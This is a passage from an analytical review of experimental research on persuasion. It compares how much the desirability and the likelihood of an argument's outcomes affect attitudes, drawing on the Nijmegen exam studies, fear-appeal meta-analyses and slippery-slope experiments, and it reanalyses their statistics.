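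Effects of that size are rare in this field. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviews 30 meta-analyses of persuasive messages; Hoeken also worked on both Nijmegen experiments. The typical difference in persuasiveness between two ways of writing a message was a correlation of .10, or about 0.2 standard deviations. For strong versus weak arguments it was .19, or about 0.4 standard deviations. So even when arguments differ in everything that makes them strong or weak, the usual effect is smaller than either Nijmegen experiment could reliably detect, and support is only part of that difference. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculate that a study needs 780 participants to have 80% power to detect a correlation of .10. The median study in the meta-analyses had 161, so the Nijmegen experiments were not unusually small for their field.

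The result of the 60-student experiment is compatible with a sizable effect. Even if readers of the strong and weak versions had the same average attitude, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) would have run from about −0.5 to +0.5 standard deviations.

In the 120-student experiment, good support raised attitudes by 0.27 points. The standard deviation within groups was about 1.15 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to +0.69 points. Support may have had no effect, or an effect larger than the 0.45 points that the researchers found for desirability. The researchers would have needed more than 500 students to have 80% power to detect an effect of 0.27 points.

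### A large dose of desirability and a small dose of support

The experiment also changed desirability much more than likelihood. Replacing the attractive outcomes with unattractive ones moved the desirability ratings by about 2.1 points on a five-point scale. Replacing good support with poor support moved the likelihood ratings by 0.36 points, and only in the follow-up, where the researchers asked about each argument right away. Because the change in desirability was about six times as large, we would expect it to have a clearer effect, even if desirability doesn't matter more to persuasion than likelihood.

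One can try to correct for this by dividing each effect on attitudes by the corresponding change in ratings. This gives 0.45 / 2.08 ≈ 0.22 points of attitude per rating point for desirability and 0.27 / 0.36 = 0.75 for likelihood. Likelihood would then appear to matter more than three times as much, reversing the original order. These ratios are unreliable, because the 0.27 may be due to chance, the 0.36 comes from other students who read the article under different conditions, and a point on one scale isn't necessarily equivalent to a point on the other. Still, the reversal suggests that the original order may depend on how much each rating changed.

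A defender of the original conclusion could reply that the small change in perceived likelihood is itself the finding. A large study should be much stronger support than one student's opinion. If replacing one with the other barely changes how likely readers think an outcome is, then good support is not much use to a persuader, whatever the reason.

This is a fair point about the step from the text to the reader's estimate of likelihood. But an experiment that hardly changes that estimate can't show much about the next step, from the estimate to the reader's attitude. People might give likelihood a lot of weight when they form an attitude and still be poor at judging it from the evidence in an article. Making the quality of the evidence easier to see would help such people, but it would be pointless for readers who didn't care about likelihood.

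### Better evidence for an unwanted outcome

The half of the experiment that used unattractive outcomes has a further problem. Hustinx and colleagues treated these outcomes as weak arguments for the exam, reasoning that fear of failure can make students work harder and that longer lectures can also count as a benefit. The students evidently disagreed, giving these outcomes an average desirability rating of 2.07, which is 0.93 below the scale's midpoint of 3. Their average rating for the attractive outcomes was 1.15 above the midpoint.

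In the expectancy-value model, better evidence for an unwanted outcome should lower attitudes. Suppose that better support raises the likelihood of every outcome by the same amount, Δb, and that the midpoint of the desirability scale counts as zero. Attitudes should then change as follows:

attractive outcomes: +1.15 × Δb
unattractive outcomes: −0.93 × Δb
average of the two: (1.15 − 0.93) / 2 × Δb = 0.11 × Δb

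The average is about a tenth of the effect for attractive outcomes alone. The researchers' test of support pooled the two halves of the experiment, so it would have shown almost no effect even if students had taken the evidence into account exactly as the model prescribes. It could not have distinguished those students from others who ignored the evidence.

The neutral point determines how close the predicted pooled effect is to zero. This is the scoring problem raised earlier in discussing the expectancy-value model. If students used 2 as their neutral point, the unattractive outcomes would be roughly neutral, and the pooled effect would be about half the effect for attractive outcomes. That would be less damaging than an effect near zero, but still a serious loss in an experiment with so little power.

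The right test is whether the effect of support depended on desirability, which is called the interaction between the two. The model predicts that better support will improve attitudes when the outcomes are attractive and worsen them when they are not. Hustinx and colleagues report how involvement interacted with desirability and with support, but not how desirability and support interacted with each other.

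It can be estimated from the group averages and standard deviations that they published. Good support raised attitudes by about 0.43 points for attractive outcomes and 0.14 points for unattractive ones. The effect was larger for attractive outcomes, as the model predicts, but it was not negative for unattractive ones. The gap between the two effects is 0.29 points with a standard error of about 0.42, which gives an F of roughly 0.5 and a p-value of about .5. (The same method comes within 0.1 of the F values that the researchers did report for desirability, for support and for the interaction of involvement with support.)

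This result is inconclusive. An interaction has about twice the standard error of a main effect, so an experiment too small to detect an effect of support was even less likely to detect this interaction. The estimated effect of 0.14 points for unattractive outcomes has a standard error of about 0.3, so the true effect could well be negative.

The 60-student experiment avoids the problem because all of its outcomes were attractive. Its closest match in the larger experiment is the half with attractive outcomes, where 60 students read either good or poor support. In that half, good support had a benefit of 0.43 points, almost as large as the 0.45 points for desirability across the whole experiment. With only 30 students in each group, the benefit of good support was not significant either (p ≈ .15).

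### A significant effect next to a non-significant one

Hustinx and colleagues conclude that the direction of people's attitudes depends mainly on desirability. O'Keefe cites both experiments in *The Argumentative Structure Of Some Persuasive Appeal Variations* when suggesting that desirability may be the key ingredient of strong arguments. Concluding that desirability matters more than support, though, would require evidence that the two effects differ, not just that one is significant and the other isn't.

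Another post on Gelman's blog, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, illustrates the mistake with two experiments. One estimates an effect of 25 and the other 10, both with a standard error of 10. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of about 14, so it could easily be due to chance.

The Nijmegen effects are closer together than that, at 0.45 and 0.27 points, each with a standard error of about 0.21. The difference is 0.18 points, with a standard error of √(0.21² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.30. If desirability and support had the same effect on attitudes, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time.

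### What still stands

The experiments do provide evidence that readers often fail to register poor support while reading an article. The sign problem doesn't affect this claim, because better evidence should make an outcome seem more likely whether the outcome is good or bad. Yet students who had read the whole article did not rate well-supported outcomes as more likely, and in both experiments they seldom wrote about the quality of the support. Low power remains a concern. The students also rated likelihood only after listing their thoughts and rating the exam, so some may have taken the evidence into account and then forgotten it. Still, the follow-up suggests that readers can tell good support from poor when asked about each argument as they reach it.

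Desirability probably affects attitudes, which fits O'Keefe's wider review of the evidence, but the effect was surprisingly small. When the researchers replaced higher grades, better teaching and higher salaries with anxiety, longer lectures and frequent job changes, attitudes fell by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. The students' general dislike of the exam may have limited how much the arguments could change their attitudes. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to almost 0.9 points.

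These experiments do not show that support has no effect on attitudes. The best available estimate comes from averaging the 60-student experiment with the attractive half of the larger one. The smaller experiment's report gives no average attitudes, but its F value was below 1, so average attitudes at the two levels of support differed by less than 0.26 standard deviations in either direction. The combined estimate for the effect of good support is therefore between about 0.05 and 0.3 standard deviations, with a margin of error of almost 0.4 either way. The true effect could be zero or as large as the usual difference between strong and weak arguments.

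The experiments also do not show how attitudes change when people actually come to think an outcome is more likely. Students rated the likelihood of the outcomes at only 2.91, just below the midpoint of the scale, even when the arguments had good support and the researchers asked about each one immediately. To find out how much likelihood matters, researchers need messages that change likelihood ratings by much more than a third of a point.

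## Connecticut attitude studies, fear appeals and slippery slopes

A group led from the University of Connecticut also varied desirability and likelihood separately and, like the Nijmegen researchers, concluded that desirability mattered more. In research on health warnings and slippery-slope arguments, however, the probability of an outcome matters about as much as how bad it would be.

### Weak arguments that drive readers away

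*Truth or Consequences* (Johnson, Smith-McLallen and colleagues, 2004), a chapter in Knowles and Linn's *Resistance and Persuasion*, argues that a message persuades by suggesting good consequences, and that their likelihood matters much less.

They began with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. They looked for experiments that used strong and weak arguments and measured attitudes either before the message or in a group that read no message. Few researchers had included such a baseline, so they found only seven studies, three of them about the university exam.

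When readers already leaned toward the proposal, strong and weak arguments increased their support equally. When readers leaned against it and the issue affected them personally, strong arguments increased support and weak ones pushed it below the baseline. So some weak arguments work as counterarguments, as Hoeken and colleagues suspected from reading the arguments.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the meta-analysis can't show whether likelihood also contributed, because it consists almost entirely of attitude scores. They therefore ran four experiments.

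In the first study, 38 students rated 24 exam arguments that Petty, Harkins and Williams had sorted into strong, weak and very weak in 1980. One group rated how good or bad each argument was (its desirability), another how likely and a third how strong. Across the 24 arguments, average strength ratings correlated at .81 with average desirability ratings and at −.08 with average likelihood ratings.

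With 24 arguments, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations run from about .60 to .91 for desirability and from about −.47 to .33 for likelihood, so chance in a small sample doesn't explain the difference. But the difference may be specific to these arguments, because Petty's team had sorted them by the thoughts they provoked. A correlation also depends on how much the arguments vary. If nearly all of them seem moderately likely, likelihood can't explain why some seem stronger, however much readers care about it.

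Johnson and colleagues report the same basic pattern in five more studies covering four issues. For two of the issues, including US–Arab relations, they took the arguments from websites. This largely resolves the concern about how Petty selected arguments, but not the concern about range.

### What made an argument "unlikely"

In the second experiment, Johnson and colleagues chose exam arguments that students had rated as good or bad and as likely or unlikely. Each participant read two arguments of one kind. The table paraphrases an example of each kind.

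| | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Prestigious universities use such exams to maintain academic excellence | Schools with such exams attract larger and better-known employers |
| Bad | The difficulty of the exam prepares people for later competitions in life | Most students would welcome the risk of failing as a challenge |

Students who read good arguments favored the exam whether or not the arguments were likely, while those who read bad arguments favored it only if they were likely. The researchers suggest that students thought wishfully about the good but unlikely arguments and accepted the bad but likely ones like bad-tasting medicine.

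This contradicts the expectancy-value model, in which a bad outcome should weaken an argument most when it is likely. But the examples don't fit their labels very well. Being prepared for later competitions is a benefit, even if a difficult exam is an unpleasant way to get it. If students saw it as a small benefit, the model predicts that a version of the argument that makes it likely will help.

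Any exam brings a risk of failing, so when students rated the argument about that risk as unlikely, they presumably doubted its claim that most students would welcome the risk. "Likelihood" here measured how believable a whole sentence was, rather than how likely the exam was to have a given result. Each kind of argument also made different claims, so the researchers never varied the likelihood of one fixed outcome.

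The third experiment used only unlikely arguments. Among 167 students, good ones produced more favorable attitudes than bad ones, and neither involvement nor source credibility made a significant difference. An analysis of the students' ratings indicated that desirability mediated the effect. However, students also rated the good arguments as more likely, although the researchers had chosen the two sets to be equally likely. An attractive promise is apparently easier to believe, so an experimenter who only makes the promise more attractive may also raise its perceived likelihood.

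Only the fourth experiment varied likelihood while keeping desirability roughly constant. In it, 107 students received arguments for raising tuition, and three versions named different uses for the money. The least likely uses were course supplies and a private bathroom in every dorm room. The moderately likely ones were underground tunnels for bad weather and subsidized taxis, and the most likely were more faculty and better food. Attitudes did not differ significantly between the versions.

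That was the fairest test of likelihood in the series, but it was weak, with about 36 students per version. By the rule given earlier, comparing the most and least likely versions could reliably detect only differences of about 0.66 standard deviations or more. The versions also differed in how plausible the promise sounded, but not in the evidence for it. A student who ignores a difference in plausibility might still respond to good evidence that the university had budgeted for the bathrooms.

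Johnson and colleagues mention two experiments from 1994 that point the other way. Wegener, Petty and Klein put people in a happy or sad mood and had them read strong arguments. People's attitudes followed how likely they judged the outcomes to be, not how desirable. Since everyone read strong arguments, the outcomes probably differed little in desirability, while mood changed how likely they seemed, so the judgment that varied more predicted attitudes.

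### A curve with two bends

Smith-McLallen's (2005) doctoral dissertation at Connecticut, *Is it true? (When) does it matter?*, reports three more studies that crossed likelihood with desirability. This time both contributed to attitudes and to how strong the arguments seemed, but desirability was again more closely related to each outcome.

When Smith-McLallen compared the versions of the arguments that participants had read, desirability and likelihood did not multiply as the expectancy-value model predicts. They did in some analyses of the participants' own ratings. Ratings may work better because they capture what each person believed, whereas two people who read the same "likely" argument can disagree about how likely the consequence is. But ratings are weaker evidence of cause and effect, since someone who already likes a proposal may rate its consequences as both better and more likely.

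In two of the studies, a cubic trend, a curve that can bend twice, best described the relation between desirability and attitudes. Smith-McLallen connects this trend with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. In that theory, each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before, which gives an S-shaped curve that is steepest around the neutral point.

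An invented equation shows the idea. Let e again be desirability, from −3 to +3, and hold likelihood constant:

contribution to attitude = e − e³/27

Raising e from 0 to 1 adds 0.96 to the attitude. Going from 1 to 2 adds 0.74, and from 2 to 3 only 0.30. Negative outcomes follow the same pattern in reverse. (Prospect theory also holds that losses weigh more than equal gains, which this equation leaves out.)

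If real attitudes follow such a curve, a persuader gains less and less by making an attractive promise more attractive, which would limit how far an AI could move people just by promising more. Desirability would also appear to have the most effect in experiments whose outcomes range from slightly bad to slightly good. The exam arguments, which mix salaries and anxiety, cover that range. The curve's flat ends could be partly an artifact of the rating scale, though, because someone who already gives a proposal nearly the top score has little room to rate it higher.

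Smith-McLallen also tested predictions from construal-level theory, which Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed to explain how people think about near and distant events. According to the theory, people think about distant events more abstractly, so they should care more about whether a distant outcome is desirable, and pay more attention to practical matters such as its probability as it gets closer. The results largely failed to support these predictions. This helps somewhat in interpreting the exam experiments, which often lowered involvement by postponing the exam for ten years. If the theory were right, the postponement might also have changed which premise students cared about.

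### Severity and vulnerability

A fear appeal warns people that something bad may happen if they do not follow a recommendation. For example, a leaflet might say that smokers who don't quit risk lung cancer. O'Keefe points out in *The Argumentative Structure Of Some Persuasive Appeal Variations* that a fear appeal is also an argument from consequences, but the consequence follows from not acting.

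In *A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change* (1975), the psychologist Ronald Rogers divided a fear appeal into three parts: how bad the threatened event would be, how probable it is, and how well the recommended response would protect against it. Researchers usually call the first part severity, which corresponds to undesirability, and the second vulnerability or susceptibility, which corresponds to likelihood. Rogers described protection motivation theory as a special case of expectancy-value theory.

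Floyd, Prentice-Dunn and Rogers (2000), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Protection Motivation Theory*, combined 65 studies with about 30,000 participants. In general, people were more inclined to protect themselves when the threat was more severe or when they were more vulnerable to it. Brewer and colleagues (2007) report separate correlations from that review of .20 for likelihood (25 studies) and .19 for severity (21 studies). These are equivalent to differences of about 0.41 and 0.39 standard deviations.

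Brewer and colleagues also cite an older review by Harrison, Mullen and Green (1992), in which the correlations with health behavior were .15 for likelihood and .08 for severity. So severity does not outweigh vulnerability in either review, and in the newer one they are practically equal.

Correlations with what people believe can mislead, however. Someone who has had a flu shot may rate the chance of catching flu as low because of the shot. This would make perceived likelihood look less important than it is. The shot should affect ratings of severity less, since a vaccinated person can still think flu is a nasty disease.

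Experiments avoid this problem by changing people's beliefs first and then measuring what they intend or do. *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (Sheeran, Harris and Epton, 2014) included only experiments that had significantly raised participants' sense of risk. That requirement would have excluded the main Nijmegen experiment as a test of likelihood. A heightened sense of risk changed intentions by 0.31 standard deviations across 217 comparisons and behavior by 0.23 across 93.

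These averages combine perceived risk with perceived severity and with emotions such as fear, so they don't show which matters most. Sheeran and colleagues found that raising perceived risk had a larger effect when severity also rose. The expectancy-value model, which multiplies the two, predicts this, but so would a model that adds them, because raising both would do more than raising one.

Other reviews confirm that fear appeals work, but they don't settle whether severity or likelihood matters more. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear appeals make a threat seem both more severe and more likely, so comparing them with weak ones can't separate the two. *Appealing to fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations across 248 samples and 27,372 people. The effect was larger when the message depicted high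 severity and susceptibility. According to Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), the overall effects in such reviews range from 0.08 to 0.52, which makes the gap between 0.20 and 0.19 negligible by comparison.

### Why health warnings might give a different answer

Vulnerability is only part of what this report calls likelihood. Someone deciding whether to get vaccinated needs to know how likely the disease is and also how much the vaccine would reduce the risk. In a simple calculation:

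expected benefit = severity × vulnerability × share of the risk removed

Suppose a person rates a disease's severity at 9, puts the chance of catching it at 0.3 and believes a vaccine removes two thirds of the risk. The expected benefit of the vaccine is 9 × 0.3 × 2/3 = 1.8. If the vaccine did nothing, the benefit would be zero, however severe or common the disease was.

The premise that vaccination leads to better health therefore depends on both of the last two terms. Comparing severity with vulnerability alone leaves out one of them, which researchers call response efficacy. Sheeran and colleagues found the largest effects, 0.98 standard deviations for intentions and 0.45 for behavior, when experiments raised people's sense of risk, response efficacy and self-efficacy (their confidence that they can do what the message recommends) all at once. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain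 came from response efficacy.

The results may also depend on what researchers measure. De Hoog, Stroebe and de Wit (2007), in *The impact of vulnerability to and severity of a health risk*, predicted that changes in vulnerability and severity would affect attitudes differently from intentions and behavior, and their meta-analysis broadly supported the theory behind this prediction. A person can think a vaccine against a terrible disease is excellent and still not get it because the disease is rare. The exam experiments measured attitudes, while the reviews by Floyd and colleagues and Sheeran and colleagues looked at intentions and behavior. Likelihood may matter more when people are deciding what to do themselves.

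The comparison may also understate the effect of severity. Most health threats already seem bad, so a message that makes one seem worse may fall on the flat end of the S-shaped curve. The exam arguments could turn a benefit into a drawback, which no fear appeal does.

### Slippery slopes

A slippery-slope argument opposes a proposal on the grounds that accepting it will lead people to accept something worse later. For example, someone might oppose voluntary identity cards by arguing that they would lead to compulsory ones. Textbooks usually class such arguments as fallacies. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, argue that some are reasonable, and that the strength of each depends on how probable and how bad the feared outcome is.

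They base this on Bayesian decision theory, in which a rational person chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is the value a person places on an outcome, and expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Corner (2008), in *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, notes that decision theory resembles the expectancy-value model, but that the model describes how people form attitudes, while decision theory prescribes how they should choose, given their own values and beliefs. By this standard, people who ignore probability are making a mistake, but a warning about an improbable outcome can still be a good argument if the outcome is catastrophic enough.

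Corner and colleagues had 60 students each read four short scenarios and rate, from 0 to 10, how convincing the arguments were. One scenario was about legalizing voluntary euthanasia. In the more alarming versions, legalization would lead to "medical murder", and in the milder ones it would make other patients feel that their lives were less worthwhile. Corner gives the full wording of the versions about medical murder. In the version where that outcome is likely, the British Medical Association warns that it will be hard to write clear guidelines for doctors. In the version where it is unlikely, there will be strict guidelines, and doctors who break them will lose their registration.

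Probability (F = 22.26) and severity (F = 28.71) both had clear effects. Since each student saw one scenario of every type, the size of each effect is proportional to the square root of its F value, so the effect of probability was about 88% as large as that of severity. Arguments with a likely but milder outcome did not differ significantly from those with an unlikely but very bad one.

The interaction between probability and severity was not significant, although decision theory and the expectancy-value model both predict one. Corner and colleagues suspect the experiment was too small and say they found the interaction in later work.

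The medical-murder versions, much like the Nijmegen experiments, paired the same outcome with different grounds for expecting it, and here readers responded to the difference. Their task was easier, though, because the scenarios were short, the grounds came just before the rating, and students had to say how convincing the argument was, not whether they favored euthanasia. The unlikely version also gave a direct reason to doubt the outcome, which is much easier to notice than a statistic whose source is slightly wrong.

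A second experiment varied only how similar the two cases in a slippery slope argument were. Students read about a fictional dispute in Finland, where land with unusually many large animal species could get protected status. A housing association didn't mind protection for one location but feared that it would lead to protection for another, which had 179 species. Students rated this argument at 4.0 out of 10 on average when the first location had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218.

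The feared outcome was the same in both cases, so the students must have been judging how likely the slide was. Others who classified the second location themselves showed the same pattern. Of the 15 who had read about 194 species, 11 said it qualified, compared with none of the 15 who had read about 218. The groups were small, but *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) reports further experiments with the same conclusion. People find a slippery-slope argument stronger when its beginning and end are more alike, and the paper describes the effect of probability as robust.

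Terrible outcomes may also persuade because of what they imply about the speaker's views. Haigh, Wood and Stewart, in *Slippery slope arguments imply opposition to change*, found that people infer from a slippery slope argument that the speaker opposes the proposal, and infer stronger opposition when the predicted outcome is worse. Someone who trusts the speaker could turn against the proposal for that reason alone, so an effect of desirability on attitudes doesn't always mean that people are weighing the outcome. The evidence in this area is still limited, and Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, count only a few lines of empirical research on the psychology of slippery-slope thinking.

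### The best-supported generalization

O'Keefe claims that desirability may be the best-supported generalization about persuasion, based on several kinds of research that look unrelated. In one study, Orbell and Hagger told people about the advantages and disadvantages of diabetes screening. People who think mostly about the present were more persuaded when the advantages were immediate and the disadvantages distant. People who think more about the future showed the opposite pattern. In another study, Cesario, Grant and Higgins promoted an after-school program as a way either to help more children succeed or to prevent more from failing. People tended to prefer the version that matched whether they were generally more concerned with achieving good things or avoiding bad ones.

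The researchers described these results in terms of personality. O'Keefe argues that the personality differences matter because they reflect what people value, and that in each case the more valued outcome persuaded more. In fear appeals, severity is how undesirable the threatened outcome is.

Work on likelihood is scattered, as O'Keefe notes, and most of the studies behind the generalization did not vary it. Fear-appeal research allows a comparison between desirability (how severe a threat is) and likelihood (how vulnerable people are to it). O'Keefe cites the review by Floyd and colleagues as evidence that more severe threats persuade better, but the same review found an equally large effect for vulnerability. Together with the slippery-slope experiments, this suggests that desirability dominated the exam experiments because of their materials and measures, and that people do not generally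 disregard likelihood.

The health research is mostly about how likely people think a harm is, whatever their reasons. A frightening story about one patient could raise that estimate as much as a good survey. If so, perceived vulnerability would have a large effect on people who couldn't tell strong evidence from weak.

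## Whether ordinary readers notice weak support

The Nijmegen results with whole articles could mean that people can't tell good evidence from bad, or that they can but often don't check. If they can't tell, they should ignore the difference in every experiment, whereas people who often don't check should respond to it in some settings and not in others. To find out which explanation is right, some of the same researchers asked people without training in argumentation what makes an argument good. They also tested arguments that broke one rule of good argument at a time, to see whether people then accepted a claim less.

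### What people say makes an argument good

Schellens, Šorm and colleagues (2017), in *Laypeople's Evaluation of Arguments*, interviewed 108 people, who each imagined applying for a job as a minister's speechwriter. They gave a strong and a weak argument for one claim, then ranked five to seven ready-made arguments for another, and explained their choices. Each person worked with only one type of argument, such as arguments from authority or from example.

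Some of the reasons people gave could apply to any argument, such as that it was irrelevant. Others were specific to the type of argument. People asked whether an authority had the right expertise, whether the two cases in an analogy were similar, and whether the action in an argument from consequences would be effective. The last question is about likelihood, and people with no standards for judging likelihood would probably not have asked it.

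Sorm lists the criteria people mentioned most often for the types of argument that can support a claim about likelihood. For authorities, many people cited expertise in the right field, trustworthiness and the ability to provide evidence. For causes, they asked whether the cause was enough to bring about the effect. For examples, they asked whether there were enough and whether they were accurate.

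An interview could also lead people to invent standards they had never used. Sorm accepts this objection but thinks it is less plausible for criteria that many people named independently.

Written tasks drew little specific criticism from pupils. When Bart Garssen asked secondary school pupils in 1997 to criticize arguments, only 11% of their comments on causal arguments were specific to that type of argument. In later research by Frans van Eemeren, Garssen and Bert Meuffels, participants almost always rated fallacies as less reasonable than sound versions of the same moves. But when the researchers asked pupils aged 15 to 17 to write down why, many left the question blank.

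People may therefore recognize a bad argument without being able to explain what is wrong with it. *On being drawn to different types of arguments* (2025), which tracked mouse movements while people judged arguments, provides similar evidence. On trials designed to create a conflict, people took about as long and hesitated about as much over correct answers as over wrong ones. The paper suggests that they may rely on implicit knowledge of the criteria.

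### One flaw at a time

People can know a standard for judging arguments without using it. In *Arguing about the likelihood of consequences* (Schellens, Hoeken and Šorm, 2014), 196 untrained people rated how far they accepted 30 claims that an action would have a certain result. Each claim came with an argument from authority, from cause to effect or from example, and the researchers wrote versions that violated nine criteria. Seven of the nine violations affected how far people accepted the claims.

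Sorm's dissertation describes in detail what is almost certainly the same experiment. The analysis included 187 readers aged 15 to 79 who were in or near a public library in Nijmegen. They read short texts, each with an argument followed by a claim, and rated their agreement with the claim from 1 to 7. Sorm had chosen claims that other people neither strongly accepted nor strongly rejected.

In one text that argued from authority, Dr. Masha van Rijn says that sales representatives feel more involved with their companies if they can use new media. In the strong version, she has a doctorate in new media and business administration and works for a government department. One text that argued from causes was about playing Mozart in home furnishing shops to raise turnover, and one that argued from examples was about ball sports for people with a balance disorder. The table gives the average drop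 in agreement for each kind of text.

| Criterion | How the weak version broke it | Drop in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The source is an expert | Van Rijn is a student | Not significant |
| The expertise is relevant | Her doctorate is in law and economics | Not significant |
| The source is trustworthy | She works for an internet provider | 0.26 |
| The source's statement matches the claim | She says only that representatives work somewhat more intensively | Not significant (p = .08) |
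| The cause is sufficient | Mozart makes shoppers stay and listen, rather than improving their mood | 0.36 |
| The cause matches the claim | Shops gain from playing popular music | 0.59 |
| The effect matches the claim | Shops gain publicity, not money | 0.36 |
| There are enough examples | One sport instead of two | 0.26 |
| The examples are typical | Water polo instead of handball | 0.16 |

The dissertation includes a tenth criterion, that examples should be diverse, but Sorm never varied it separately from typicality. If it is left out, the two of the nine criteria that failed would be the expert's level and field of expertise. The other seven include the mismatched statement, which fell just short of significance in the dissertation. The typicality result is also shaky because Sorm used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed test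 would give a p-value of about .08.

The significant drops range from about 0.1 to 0.45 standard deviations. That is reasonable for a single flaw, since the gap between strong and weak arguments is usually about 0.4 standard deviations when they differ in everything at once. In *The impact of argument strength in health communication*, Hoeken similarly summarizes the wider research as showing that arguments that meet the criteria are more convincing, but that the difference is fairly small and appears only when people pay attention.

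Some of the weak versions also weren't very weak. Shoppers who stay longer might well spend more, so a longer stay isn't obviously a worse reason to expect higher turnover than a better mood. At the end, Sorm asked readers how probable each causal step was, and two of the texts about sufficient causes failed this check. Without them, the effect rose from about 0.23 to 0.57 of its standard deviation between readers, as one would expect if people respond to support whenever they can see the difference.

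The drops show that people took the quality of the support into account. But because no group read the claims without arguments, we can't tell whether the weak arguments persuaded people a little, had no effect, or turned them against the claims.

Hoeken and colleagues ran a parallel experiment in 2012 with 235 untrained participants and 30 claims that some consequence was desirable. They varied the grounds for calling it desirable, and most but not all violations of the standards for a good argument affected participants' judgments. So people have standards for supporting claims about both desirability and likelihood, and they apply most of them in both cases. The results give no sign that people are especially likely to miss poor support for likelihood, but we can't tell which premise they judge more strictly because the two experiments used partly different types of argument.

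### Noticing a flaw without acting on it

The results for the expertise criteria are the best evidence that people can hold a standard and not apply it. Relevant expertise was among the criteria people mentioned most often in the interviews. After rating all the claims, Sorm's readers judged the competence of some of the sources, and for all but two texts they rated a source with a doctorate in the wrong field as less competent than a relevant expert. Yet they had accepted that source's claims about as readily as the expert's.

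Sorm offers several explanations. Readers may have noticed the irrelevant doctorate only when the later question drew their attention to it. They may care more about whether a source has something to gain. Or, because they knew little about the subject, they may have deferred to anyone who seemed to have thought about it. Checking an argument also takes effort, because a reader has to understand it, recall the right questions and answer them while deciding whether to agree with the claim.

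This result is not firm, though, because Sorm's test could reliably detect only drops of about 0.3 points. It could have missed an effect of expertise as large as the 0.26 points for trustworthiness. A test of all five authority versions together found no significant difference (p = .16), but it did find one once Sorm left out the texts that had failed the checks. Other experiments have found that expertise matters, including work Sorm cites by Jos Hornikx and Hoeken, in which Dutch university students were more persuaded by experts in the relevant field.

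Sorm's own pilot study, with 100 participants, gave mixed results. One text argued that banning alcohol for people under sixteen would reduce vandalism. Its source was either a man who had owned a club for more than twenty years or a top ice skater, and agreement did not differ significantly between the two (p = .12). People did respond to relevant expertise when the claim was that something was desirable or necessary. Each combination had only one text, so the difference between the kinds of claim may be due to the particular texts.

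Before the pilot, 25 other people compared the strong and weak arguments side by side. They preferred the strong version of every argument but one, for which most saw no difference and nobody preferred the weak version. A direct comparison makes a flaw easy to see, but readers of an article or a chatbot's answer seldom have a better version for comparison.

How researchers ask the question also matters. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri (2022), in *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy?*, describe a study in which people asked to judge how well a reason supported a claim instead judged how plausible it was. In another, people who wrote counterarguments mostly disputed the truth of the premises and seldom asked whether the premises supported the conclusion. They did better when they rated believability and support separately. This again suggests that people can judge support better than they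 usually do.

### Single arguments and whole articles

These results favor the second explanation of the Nijmegen findings, that people have standards but don't always apply them. The later texts made those standards much easier to apply, because each had only two or three sentences and readers rated the claim right after reading the argument for it. Readers of the Nijmegen articles gave their opinion only at the end.

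Reading 34 arguments in a row might also make people more critical than usual. If so, they should have become better at spotting flaws as they read. Sorm tested whether each kind of flaw had more effect the second time it appeared and found no significant difference, which is mildly reassuring.

The later experiment could also reliably detect smaller differences, about 0.24 standard deviations compared with about 0.5 in the larger Nijmegen experiment, because every reader rated both well and poorly supported claims. The earlier design would probably have missed many of the effects that Sorm found.

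The studies also asked readers different questions. Sorm asked whether they agreed that playing Mozart leads to higher turnover, which is a claim about likelihood. The Nijmegen researchers asked about readers' attitudes toward the exam, so a change in perceived likelihood would appear in the results only if it also changed readers' overall opinions.

Even readers who notice poor support and respond to it may barely change their attitudes, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a rating of 1 means a probability of 0 and a rating of 7 means a probability of 1. A sufficient cause raised average agreement from 3.97 to 4.33, or from about 0.50 to 0.56 in probability. If a reader values the outcome at +3, this increase adds 0.06 × 3 = 0.18 to the outcome's contribution to the attitude. Replacing that outcome with one valued at +1 would reduce the contribution by 0.56 × 2 = 1.1, about six times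 as much.

In Sorm's pilot, half of the participants rated whether an argument was good support for its claim, and the other half rated whether they agreed with the claim. For arguments from authority, the gap between strong and weak versions was about the same in both groups. For causal arguments, the gap was somewhat larger in the group that rated support, but the difference was not quite significant (p = .06). Argument strength therefore affected agreement with the claim, measured directly after the argument, almost as much as it affected ratings of the argument itself.

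Improving an argument for a policy seems to raise readers' ratings of the argument more than their agreement with the policy. Hornikx and colleagues had 121 people read arguments for proposals such as a subsidy for eco-friendly washing machines. Better support raised ratings of argument strength by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale, but raised agreement with the proposals by only about 0.1 points, which was not significant (p = .14). More desirable outcomes raised the strength ratings by 0.22 points but did not raise agreement.

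The experiment was small, with about five people rating each version of an argument on each measure. The researchers also varied desirability only mildly, for example by promising a significant or a slight fall in water bills. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to treat ratings of an argument as a measure of persuasion. People can think less of an argument without changing their opinion of what it recommends, perhaps because they already had other reasons for that opinion.

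### Conclusions people already favor

Sorm avoided claims that people strongly accepted or rejected because prior opinions can influence how they judge an argument. But many of the subjects where AI persuasion is a worry involve such claims. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports on three experiments, published in *Cognition*, in which people's prior beliefs mattered more than argument quality when they evaluated political arguments.

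Hoeken expects the same in health communication about food and exercise, where pleasure, beauty and culture are involved. People may pick apart strong arguments against their own view and give too much credit to weak ones for it. Because of this tendency, called myside bias, people who have a standard for judging arguments may not apply it evenly.

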